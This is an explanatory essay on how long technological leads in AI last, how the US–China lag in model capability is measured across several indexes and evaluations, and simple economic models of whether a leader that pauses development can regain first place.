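# How Long Technological Leads Last, and Whether a Lost Lead in AI Can Be Regained

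## What it means to lose a technological lead for good

A technological lead is the distance between the party with the most advanced version of a technology and a party trying to match it. People in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that a party that falls behind once will stay behind. Their concern is usually that the United States will fall behind China.

American politicians of both parties warn against falling behind China on AI. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who said, "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". It also quotes Republicans such as Vice President JD Vance, who fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans living under Chinese-controlled AI. According to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay critical of the idea, the dominant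 view in Washington is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do every task humans can do) gains a durable and possibly permanent lead. The most exact version of this claim comes from an economic model of two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study. It finds that falling behind becomes "essentially permanent" under some conditions, but that the gap closes under others.

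### Models, training and the frontier

The technology at issue is the general-purpose AI model, a computer program that can write text, produce code, answer questions and do many other things. A model gains these abilities through training rather than having them written out by hand. The developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These connection strengths are numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as capturing what the model has learned. A lead in AI is therefore partly contained in a file. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes theirs an open-weight model, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

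Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model also uses compute each time it answers a question.

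Researchers compare AI models by giving them the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow field, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, Bengio and colleagues note that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in real work.

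The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. The leader is the party at the frontier, and a follower is a party trying to catch up. A party can lead on one measure and follow on another. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, lists four fronts of competition between the United States and China: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. Anthropic considers model capability the most important. The newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly distinguishes matching the best models from matching the economic results that come from them. A claim that a party has lost or regained a lead therefore needs to specify the measure. Regaining a lead means returning to first place on the same measure after another party has held it.

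### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call the loss of a lead irreversible may mean any of three situations, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The mildest form of loss is lost rank, where someone else is now first. A football club that finishes second this season may win the league next year if it buys better players or its rival has a bad run. Calling lost rank irreversible is a prediction that later efforts to regain it will fail, and past records are direct evidence on that. A researcher can choose a fixed measure, list who ranked first on it at each date, and look for parties that lost first place and later regained it. A single return disproves the claim that first place is never regained, but it does not show that returns are common or quick. A short list with no returns shows very little either way.

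A widening gap is a stronger idea, because effort is no longer enough to close it. Credit-card debt works like this. Someone who owes $1,000 at 30 per cent annual interest and repays $400 a year will clear the debt, because the first year's interest is only $300. Someone who owes $2,000 on the same terms will never clear it with the same repayments, because the first year's interest is $600 and the debt grows every year.

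A lead can behave in the same way if being ahead helps a party to get further ahead. Let *g* be the gap between leader and follower today. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which the leader's advantages feed on themselves, after subtracting whatever knowledge leaks to the follower. Let *e* be the amount that the follower's own extra effort takes off the gap in a year. Next year's gap is then

*g*(1 + *r*) − *e*.

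If *r* is negative, the gap shrinks even without special effort. If *r* is positive, the follower closes the gap only while *g* is smaller than *e*/*r*, which is about $1,333 in the debt example. A follower that starts below this threshold catches up, while one that makes the same effort but starts above it falls further behind every year. The outcome therefore depends on how large the gap has become by the time the follower responds.

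Sytsma's model is much fuller than this sketch. It tracks gaps in the technology's quality, in how widely each economy uses it, in hardware and, in some versions, in capital. He runs thousands of simulations because nobody knows the true parameter values. They show a related pattern, in which a follower gains far more by acting while the gap is small than by acting later. He reserves the term "first-mover advantage" for a lead with a time limit. His "decisive economic advantage" is a regime in which the gap reinforces itself until none of the follower's feasible policies can restore the balance. This advantage is permanent only in the absence of large outside shocks and over the timescales that matter for strategy.

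Other writers talk about compounding more loosely. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms, because more compute allows more experiments, and then to "a durable lead in AI itself". It hopes the United States can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would hold back, so its argument should be checked, though not dismissed for that reason.

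To show that a gap is widening, one needs its size at several dates and some idea of how hard the follower was trying in between, since a gap will normally grow if the follower does nothing. The unit also matters, because a gap can grow in points while staying the same in time. Epoch AI found that its frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), against 6 points a year for models without that ability. A follower half a year behind would be about 3 points back at the slower pace and 7 at the faster one.

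A technological lead can last for decades without widening. Arbel and Tokson give two examples of leads that have lasted that long: the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and stealth aircraft. They attribute both to industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down. But a follower can also stay the same distance behind for decades because it never spends enough to take the lead. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what keeps the follower behind. For AI, Sytsma suggests tracking how fast its use is spreading, how heavily each side is investing in hardware, and how much the use of a model helps to improve it.

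In the remaining situation, the follower catches up too late for it to matter, because the leader has already done something that can't be undone. For example, if two heirs have to sort their late mother's papers, one might get to the house a day early and burn the letters. The other heir has the same access to the house by the next evening but can't recover the letters.

Some people think the first actor with sufficiently powerful AI could use it to become the main arbiter of humanity's future, an idea that Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, sets out in order to examine. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the picture of AI development as a race, think a military contest could have a lasting winner only if one side conquered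 the other, destroyed its ability to do AI research, or threatened it with annihilation so credibly that it submitted for good.

A country could also lose a technological lead for good in ways milder than conquest. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards for the technology. Standards are hard to replace once other countries have built on them.

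Judging whether a lead is lost for good requires evidence of how long the lead lasts, how long the irreversible act would take, and whether the leader would have both the means and the will to carry it out. Sytsma similarly separates the capacity to dominate from the political intention to do so. A six-month lead could be more than long enough for some irreversible acts but far too short for others. Rankings of models are of little help in judging any of this.

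### A company's lead and a country's lead

A company leads in AI when its best model is better than every other company's. A country leads when one of its companies has built a better model than anyone in any other country. When one American company takes the lead from another, the United States still leads.

AI companies often lose the lead and regain it. OpenAI's o1 set the record on Epoch AI's index in December 2024. Google DeepMind took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back with o3 on 16 April. The margins of error that Epoch AI gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, so the scores alone do not prove that o3 was better. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* covers a longer period of the same data. First place changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. That count is by model, so it also rises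 when a company replaces its own top model.

National standings barely changed over the same years. From 2023 to at least December 2025, every model at the frontier of the index came from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

Turnover among the leading companies is therefore a poor guide to what would happen between countries. OpenAI and Google can both buy the best chips that American suppliers sell, but a Chinese company faces export controls on those chips, so its route back to the front after a setback would be different. The distinction also affects how much a slowdown would reduce a country's lead. If the leading American company stops work for three months while everyone else carries on, the national lead can shrink only to the second-best American company's lead over foreign rivals, because that company's model then becomes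 the country's best. If a law stops all American companies for three months, the national lead shrinks by the full three months.

### The argument against slowing down

In politics, the claim that a lost lead stays lost is used mainly in arguments about whether the United States should regulate AI or slow its development. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also publishes on AI risk, describes and then disputes the argument that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said American legislators hear the objection that if the United States slows itself down, China will jump ahead and beat it. He called the objection "absolutely correct", though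 he was looking for a way to have safety rules as well.

Amodei later made the comparison of times explicit in a September 2026 essay that argues for deliberately slowing frontier development. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead that American companies hold, and that if they slow by more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, quotes this passage. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing safe, and none of them had a clear answer.

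Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Slowing costs time. If American companies slow down, by law or by choice, they reach each new level of capability later than they otherwise would.
2. The rival does not slow. Chinese companies go on at the speed they would have kept anyway.
3. The time lost exceeds the lead. The delay is longer than the time by which American companies were ahead, so Chinese companies reach the frontier first.
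4. The rival's lead then lasts. Once China is in front, the United States cannot get back there, or can do so only when it no longer matters.

In this passage, Amodei states the second and third premises and assumes the first, but he doesn't estimate how long China would stay ahead. The fourth premise has to supply that estimate, and its claim depends on what "irreversible" means. The word could mean that American companies try to retake first place and fail, that China's lead grows faster than any American effort can reduce it, or that China uses its time in front to do something nobody can reverse.

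## How far behind the followers are, and how that is measured

The argument against slowing down compares the length of a delay with the American lead, so making it requires an estimate of that lead in months. In 2026, estimates of China's lag ranged from about six weeks to about a year. Much of the difference came from measuring different things.

### Counting backwards and counting forwards

Suppose two cyclists are ten kilometres apart on the same road, with the front rider going 30 kilometres an hour and the rear rider going 20. The front rider passed the rear rider's current position 20 minutes ago, but the rear rider needs 30 minutes to reach the front rider's current position.

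The 20 minutes correspond to the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The 30 minutes correspond to the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. If *G* is the gap in capability, and *L* and *F* are the yearly speeds of leader and follower, then

backward-looking lag = *G*/*L*, and forward-looking lag = *G*/*F*.

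The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If the leader is 7 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is 8.4 months if the follower gains 10 points a year, and 4.2 months if it gains 20. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped work altogether.

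Most published figures are nevertheless backward-looking. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a forward-looking figure is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about each side's compute, talent and gains from using AI.

Even the backward-looking lag is awkward to calculate, because companies release models at intervals. A follower's score usually falls between the scores of two older models from the leader, and the lag can be measured from either one's release date. The alternative is to fit a line through each side's best models and measure the time between the lines. This reduces the effect of release timing, but it also hides real breaks in the trend.

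### How the two main indexes work

A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor guide, because developers rarely run every model on the same tests, and because ten points on an easy test mean less than ten on a hard one. Epoch AI deals with both problems by using item response theory, a method for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The method assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, *c*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *d*, which is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope, *s*, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

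1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))).

Epoch AI then finds the values that best reproduce all the models' actual scores. A model evaluated on only some of the tests can still receive a number. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models. The drawback is that a model with excellent coding and weak mathematics gets a single number somewhere in between.

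Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its index more simply, as a weighted combination of chosen benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. According to scaling01, 58 per cent of the weight goes to short coding problems and to tasks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps using tools. The index doesn't adjust for how difficult each benchmark is. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which is different from general capability but may matter more to a company choosing a coding assistant.

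### Kimi K3, from six weeks to eleven months

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking on the comparison site Arena, and that it was priced 40 per cent lower. American officials had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

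K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. scaling01 calculates a backward-looking lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from these ages.

The same writer then used the first test results to calculate a preliminary Epoch Capabilities Index score of 155.5 for K3. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. By 1 September, Epoch AI had its own score of 157.3, which falls between the same two models.

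The lag is longer on this index largely because it covers subjects in which K3 is weaker. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot chose to publish results, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. Both estimates can be right, because K3 was weeks behind at the work that Artificial Analysis weights most heavily and about five months behind across a wider range.

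The longest lag estimates are for Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic released to a limited group on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI had no score for it, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161. If the trend for all leading Chinese models continues, one of them will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out. On Moonshot's own trend, its models will reach that score in late December 2026, after 8.6 months.

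scaling01 calls these forward-looking lags, but the clock starts in April, when K3 did not yet exist. Counted from K3's release, the wait is between five and eight months. Most of the apparent jump from "five months behind" to "eight to eleven months behind" therefore comes from starting the count more than three months earlier. The slower Chinese trend explains the rest.

### The record since 2023

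Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between January 2023 and December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest before May 2024, while no Chinese model had yet passed GPT-4.

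The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 can also be used to measure how long each American record lasted before a Chinese model reached the same score. This is the forward-looking lag, measured after the fact. The table starts with the first reasoning models.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
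| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
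| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | none by 1 Sept 2026 | | over 5.9 |

The ten completed waits average 6.5 months and show no steady trend. A small difference in a model's score can change an individual wait substantially. Qwen3-235B Thinking reached Gemini 2.5 Pro's level with only 0.14 of a point to spare, and each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. Had it scored slightly lower, the wait would have been six months instead of 3.8, because the next Chinese model to reach that level came out at the end of September 2025.

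The measured lag also depends on the date. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American models had passed its score 7.1 months earlier. The release of K3 the next day cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September no Chinese company had beaten K3, and the lag had grown to 5.9 months. The gap is therefore narrowest in headlines written just after a big Chinese release.

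The gap between open-weight and closed models overlaps with the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months and 8 points from January to May 2026. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of statistical re-runs. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

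CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. Epoch AI's score for the same model, 149.2, is just below GPT-5's. This agreement is reassuring because CAISI, unlike Epoch AI, is an agency of one of the two competitors. But Kimi K2.6 was the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index at the time, so China's lag was probably a little shorter than V4 Pro's.

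CAISI's next evaluation found a smaller gap. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this Chinese open-weight model from June 2026 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. For general capability, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind, a smaller gap than two years earlier.

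K3 narrowed the cyber gap further but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on the second test.

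### Why a gap of 2.7 per cent can still be months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. A few months later, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent, which it called a record low, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The two organisations measure different things, so Bloomberg's figure can be a record low even though Stanford's earlier figure was smaller.

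A percentage gap doesn't convert into months without knowing how fast the leader was improving at that level. Suppose the leader scores 80 out of 100 on a test and the follower scores 70, which the leader scored six months ago. A year later the leader scores 92 and the follower 88. The leader's progress has slowed near the top of the scale, and it passed 88 eight months ago. The gap has fallen from 12.5 per cent to about 4 per cent, while the lag has grown from six months to eight.

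CAISI's results for V4 Pro show a similar pattern. On one set of competition mathematics problems it scored 96 per cent, the same as OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5, because both were so close to the maximum that the test could barely separate them. On PortBench, which tests models on rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Someone who averaged only the mathematics tests would conclude that China had caught up.

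Percentage gaps are also meaningful only on a scale with a meaningful zero. K3 trails Fable 5 by 3.2 per cent on Epoch AI's index, but this doesn't show that the models are nearly tied. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the gap would drop to 2 per cent with no change in the models.

### Unreleased models and training for the test

All these figures depend on models that outsiders can test. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), the company behind the GLM models, thinks the gap may be widening because American companies have many strong models that they have not released. His view carries some weight because he has a commercial interest in saying that Chinese models have caught up.

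Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much release delays affect the measured lag. Anthropic's staff had access to a version by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. If American companies always held models back for six weeks and Chinese companies released theirs at once, the true lag would be about six weeks longer than the measured one. Chinese companies presumably hold models back too, so only the difference between the two delays matters, and nobody outside the companies knows it. Models that companies never release are a bigger problem, because outside measurements never include them.

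Developers can also train a model towards well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly for this reason. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which included private tests and committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, estimated a lag of eight months. The difference could come from training for the tests or from DeepSeek choosing to report the benchmarks on which its model does well. Either way, a buyer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would underestimate the lag by about six months.

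Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may also make a follower look closer to the leader than its own research would have brought it. Unlike training for the test, distillation can pass on real ability.

### Has the lag changed?

The one large change came in 2024. China needed 14 months to produce a model better than GPT-4, longer than any wait in the table. But part of the early lag had little to do with China, because American progress on the index had stalled. Claude 3 Opus took the record almost a year after GPT-4 and beat it by only 0.3 of a point. While the leader's score stays the same and the follower's remains just below it, the backward-looking lag grows by a day every day, even if the follower is improving.

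Measurements disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since late 2024. UK AISI reports that the cyber lag has shrunk. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but that compares only two models, tested about two months apart. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months to four. Together, these measurements suggest that the lag has stayed between about four and nine months and may have shrunk slightly in 2026. David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is in the upper part of that range.

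Nobody can be confident about a change of a month or two in the lag. The margin of error for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and that range alone is consistent with a lag at release of three to seven months. Epoch AI also revises old scores as new results arrive. Its score for DeepSeek-V3.2 has risen by almost two points since its analysis of the 2025 data, which equals about seven weeks of progress at the American pace of 14 points a year. The evidence that China was still behind is much stronger. American companies had set every record on the index up to 1 September 2026, and the top of K3's margin of error was below the central scores of the best American models.

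## Why leads shrink or grow

The American lead over China in AI has stayed fairly steady since late 2024, although both countries have improved quickly. Economists studied such leads long before modern AI, mostly in patent races between companies and in cases where one country overtook another in manufacturing. They reached opposite conclusions about whether leads grow or shrink because they made different assumptions about how much a lead speeds up the leader and how much it helps the follower.

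### What the leader gains by being first

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists three benefits of entering a market first. The pioneer learns from experience and may win the patents, it can buy scarce inputs before its rivals want them, and it keeps customers who would find it costly to switch. The paper also lists advantages of entering later. A latecomer can free-ride on the pioneer's spending and wait to see which ideas work. It may also find a way in when the technology changes, especially if the pioneer is slow to adapt.

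The evidence that pioneers usually win was weaker than its popularity suggested. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman himself became perhaps the loudest sceptic, partly because many early studies counted companies as pioneers when they had entered after the real pioneer failed. If the first company in a market goes bankrupt and the second survives for 20 years, a researcher who studies the market afterwards will record the second as the pioneer, which makes pioneers look more successful than they were.

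Increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, are a stronger reason to expect leads to last. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once slightly more drivers happen to keep left, that side becomes safer, and soon everyone uses it.

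*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how a technology can keep its lead. Suppose two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. One kind gets ten more units of value from technology A, the other gets ten more from technology B, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds one unit to its value for both kinds. At first, all buyers choose their favourite. But if A happens to get more than ten buyers ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B are better off with A. Everyone chooses A from then on, although B might have been the better technology in the long run. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo this.

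However, Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to everyone. His model explains why a technology keeps its lead, not why its inventor does. If the whole world settles on one way of building AI models, Chinese companies can use it as well as American ones can. Lock-in is a greater danger for a follower when someone owns the winning technology, as with a cloud platform.

### When the follower gives up

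A follower may also stay behind because it stops trying. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which the first company to make a discovery takes the prize. In the simplest case, two companies do research at the same fixed pace, and each company's chance of making the discovery on any given day rises with its experience. The prize is big enough to pay for one research programme but not two.

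A company that starts one day before its rival will always have one more day of experience. If both carry on, it will therefore be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The other company would then have to quit and would have wasted its money, so it does better to quit at the start, even though its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

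This result depends on the follower having no way to get ahead. It changes if each company learns about its rival's progress only after a delay, and can either move one step at a time or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower can then sprint before the leader reacts. Two companies that are level both sprint when the finish is near. A company one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits, while a company two or more steps behind always quits, even for a larger prize.

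*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes Vickers's work with Christopher Harris on how large a lead must be to make a rival quit. Whether the rival quits depends on the size of the lead and on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A player that mainly wants to stop its rival from winning has some advantage, which may be relevant to governments. In a version that includes luck, nobody quits completely, but both sides try much less hard once one of them has a lead.

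Chinese AI companies have been behind for more than three years and are still competing, so AI has not been much like a patent race so far. One reason is that a company that is behind can still make money by selling a slightly worse model at a lower price. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, although most people who use Claude don't go through it. The patent-race models would fit better if the first party to reach some level of AI took everything, as people who expect a decisive strategic advantage believe. A follower that shared this belief and saw no way to get ahead might stop racing.

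### What the follower gains by being behind

*Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) is the classic account of catching up. Gerschenkron accepted that nineteenth-century Germany broadly followed England's earlier path. But a latecomer could borrow machines and methods that the leader had to invent, and it had to raise a lot of capital quickly. He thought that the further behind a country was, the more it relied on special institutions to supply this capital, and the more coercive those institutions became.

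Borrowing technology can bring a follower almost level with the leader, but overtaking requires something else. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers an explanation based on wages. In its model, technology usually improves in small steps as producers gain experience. The leading country produces the most and learns the most, so its lead grows. Occasionally a new technology arrives that works badly at first but will eventually be better.

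Suppose a worker in the leading country makes ten units a day with the old method and would make six with the new one. A worker in the poorer country makes four units with the old method and six with the new one, for half the pay. If the daily wages are £200 and £100, each unit costs about:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | £20 | £33 |
| Poorer country | £25 | £17 |

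Companies in the leading country sensibly keep the old method, while companies in the poorer country adopt the new one. By the time the new method overtakes the old, the poorer country has years of experience with it.

Brezis and colleagues think something like this happened when the Dutch, who dominated shipping and banking, left cotton spinning to the English. Dutch income per person was about 50 per cent higher than Britain's in 1700 but lower by 1820. Brezis and colleagues also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which did not happen.

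"Leapfrogging in International Competition" names four conditions for a lagging country to overtake the leader. Wages must be much higher in the leading country. The new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers. Experience with the old technology must not help much with the new one, and the new one must eventually turn out much better.

AI meets these conditions poorly. The leading company introduced reasoning models in 2024. According to Epoch AI, many of the most notable innovations came from companies with a lot of compute, such as OpenAI and Google, partly because testing new ideas uses so much of it. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about half as much as those at OpenAI and Anthropic, after adjusting for living costs, but low wages don't make chips cheaper. One argument on the other side is that a company with less compute has more reason to try risky methods that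 might save a lot of it, while the leader loses more money when an experimental training run fails.

A follower must also understand what it borrows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a company's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. They cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. Companies gain this background knowledge partly by doing their own research, so a follower that cuts its research budget and relies on copying will become worse at copying. They also warn that a company that doesn't invest in a field early may lose the chance to develop any ability in it. The same could happen to a leader that stops work for long enough.

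### A small model of a lead

A simple model can combine these forces. It is an original illustration with round numbers, not anyone's estimate or forecast.

Let *G* be the gap between leader and follower, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leader gains *a* points a year through its own work, and the follower gains *b*. The follower also gains *s* points a year for every point by which it trails, because there is more to copy when the leader is further ahead. This is the spillover. The yearly rate at which the gap changes is then

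d*G*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*) − *sG*.

Suppose *a* is 15, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier. Suppose *b* is 7 and *s* is 1. When the gap is small, the leader's faster progress widens it. As it widens, the follower finds more to copy and speeds up. The gap stops changing when the two effects cancel, at

(*a* − *b*)/*s* = 8 points,

which is about six months of progress at the leader's speed. If a breakthrough pushes the gap up to 12 points, half of the extra four points disappear in about eight months.

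At a gap of eight points, the follower gains 15 points a year, the same as the leader, although it could gain only 7 on its own. A steady lag can therefore result from a weaker party copying a stronger one, and doesn't show that the two are equally strong.

Copying alone never takes the follower past the leader. As the gap approaches zero, so does the spillover, and a follower with *b* below *a* falls back again. Epoch AI similarly argues, without a model, that a company with little compute has a chance of overtaking the leader only if it develops new methods faster, and that copying mainly helps it catch up. Epoch AI adds that leaders also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models. This means *s* should be read as the follower's net benefit from copying.

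### When the leader stops

If the leader stops all AI development while it is 8 points ahead, the follower catches up in about nine months by doing its own work and copying what the leader has already done. After that, the follower has nothing left to copy, so it pulls ahead through its own work alone, at 7 points a year.

If the former leader restarts after 18 months, it is about five points behind. But it can now copy the new leader, and its own work still adds 15 points a year, so it regains first place about six months after restarting.

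The former leader can recover this way only if it kept its researchers, chips and funding through the stop, or can get them back quickly. If it restarted at 10 points a year instead of 15, it would take a year to regain the lead. At 7 points or fewer, it would never get back in front unless something else changed.

### The point of no return

The model so far leaves out research feedback, the speed-up that comes from using AI to do AI research. Suppose the party in front gains an extra *r* points a year for every point of its lead, because it has better AI to help its researchers. The equation becomes

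d*G*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*) + (*r* − *s*)*G*.

If *r* is smaller than *s*, the gap still settles, but at a higher level. With *r* at 0.5, that level is 16 points instead of 8. A growing gap is therefore not enough to show that a lead has become permanent, since it may later settle at a higher level.

If *r* is larger than *s*, the gap has no resting point and behaves like the credit-card debt from earlier, with *r* − *s* as the interest rate and *a* − *b* as the repayment. Whoever is far enough in front pulls further away, even if it is the weaker party. A stronger party that has fallen behind can return only if the gap is less than

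(*a* − *b*)/(*r* − *s*).

With *r* at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the point of no return is eight points. That would be very strong feedback, since an eight-point lead would more than double the leader's speed. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the advantage companies got from using their own AI for research was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

The table shows how long a leader that stops research needs to regain first place after it restarts. In both columns, the leader was eight points ahead when it stopped, and it gets no feedback while stopped.

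| Length of stop | Time to regain the lead, no feedback | Time to regain the lead, *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 15 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | never |
| 24 months | 9 months | never |

Without feedback, recovery takes a little longer after a longer stop. With strong feedback, stopping for a few more months can make recovery impossible instead of just slow, because the rival crosses the point of no return about 16 months after the stop begins. In both cases, the leader keeps its lead if it stops for less than nine months.

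### What the model leaves out

The numbers were chosen to produce a lag of about six months, and others would fit just as well. If the follower gained 11 points a year by itself and *s* were only 0.5, the gap would still settle at eight points. But after an 18-month stop, the former leader would need 19 months to regain first place instead of six. The lag is the same in both cases, so telling which is closer to the truth requires separate evidence about how much of the follower's progress comes from copying.

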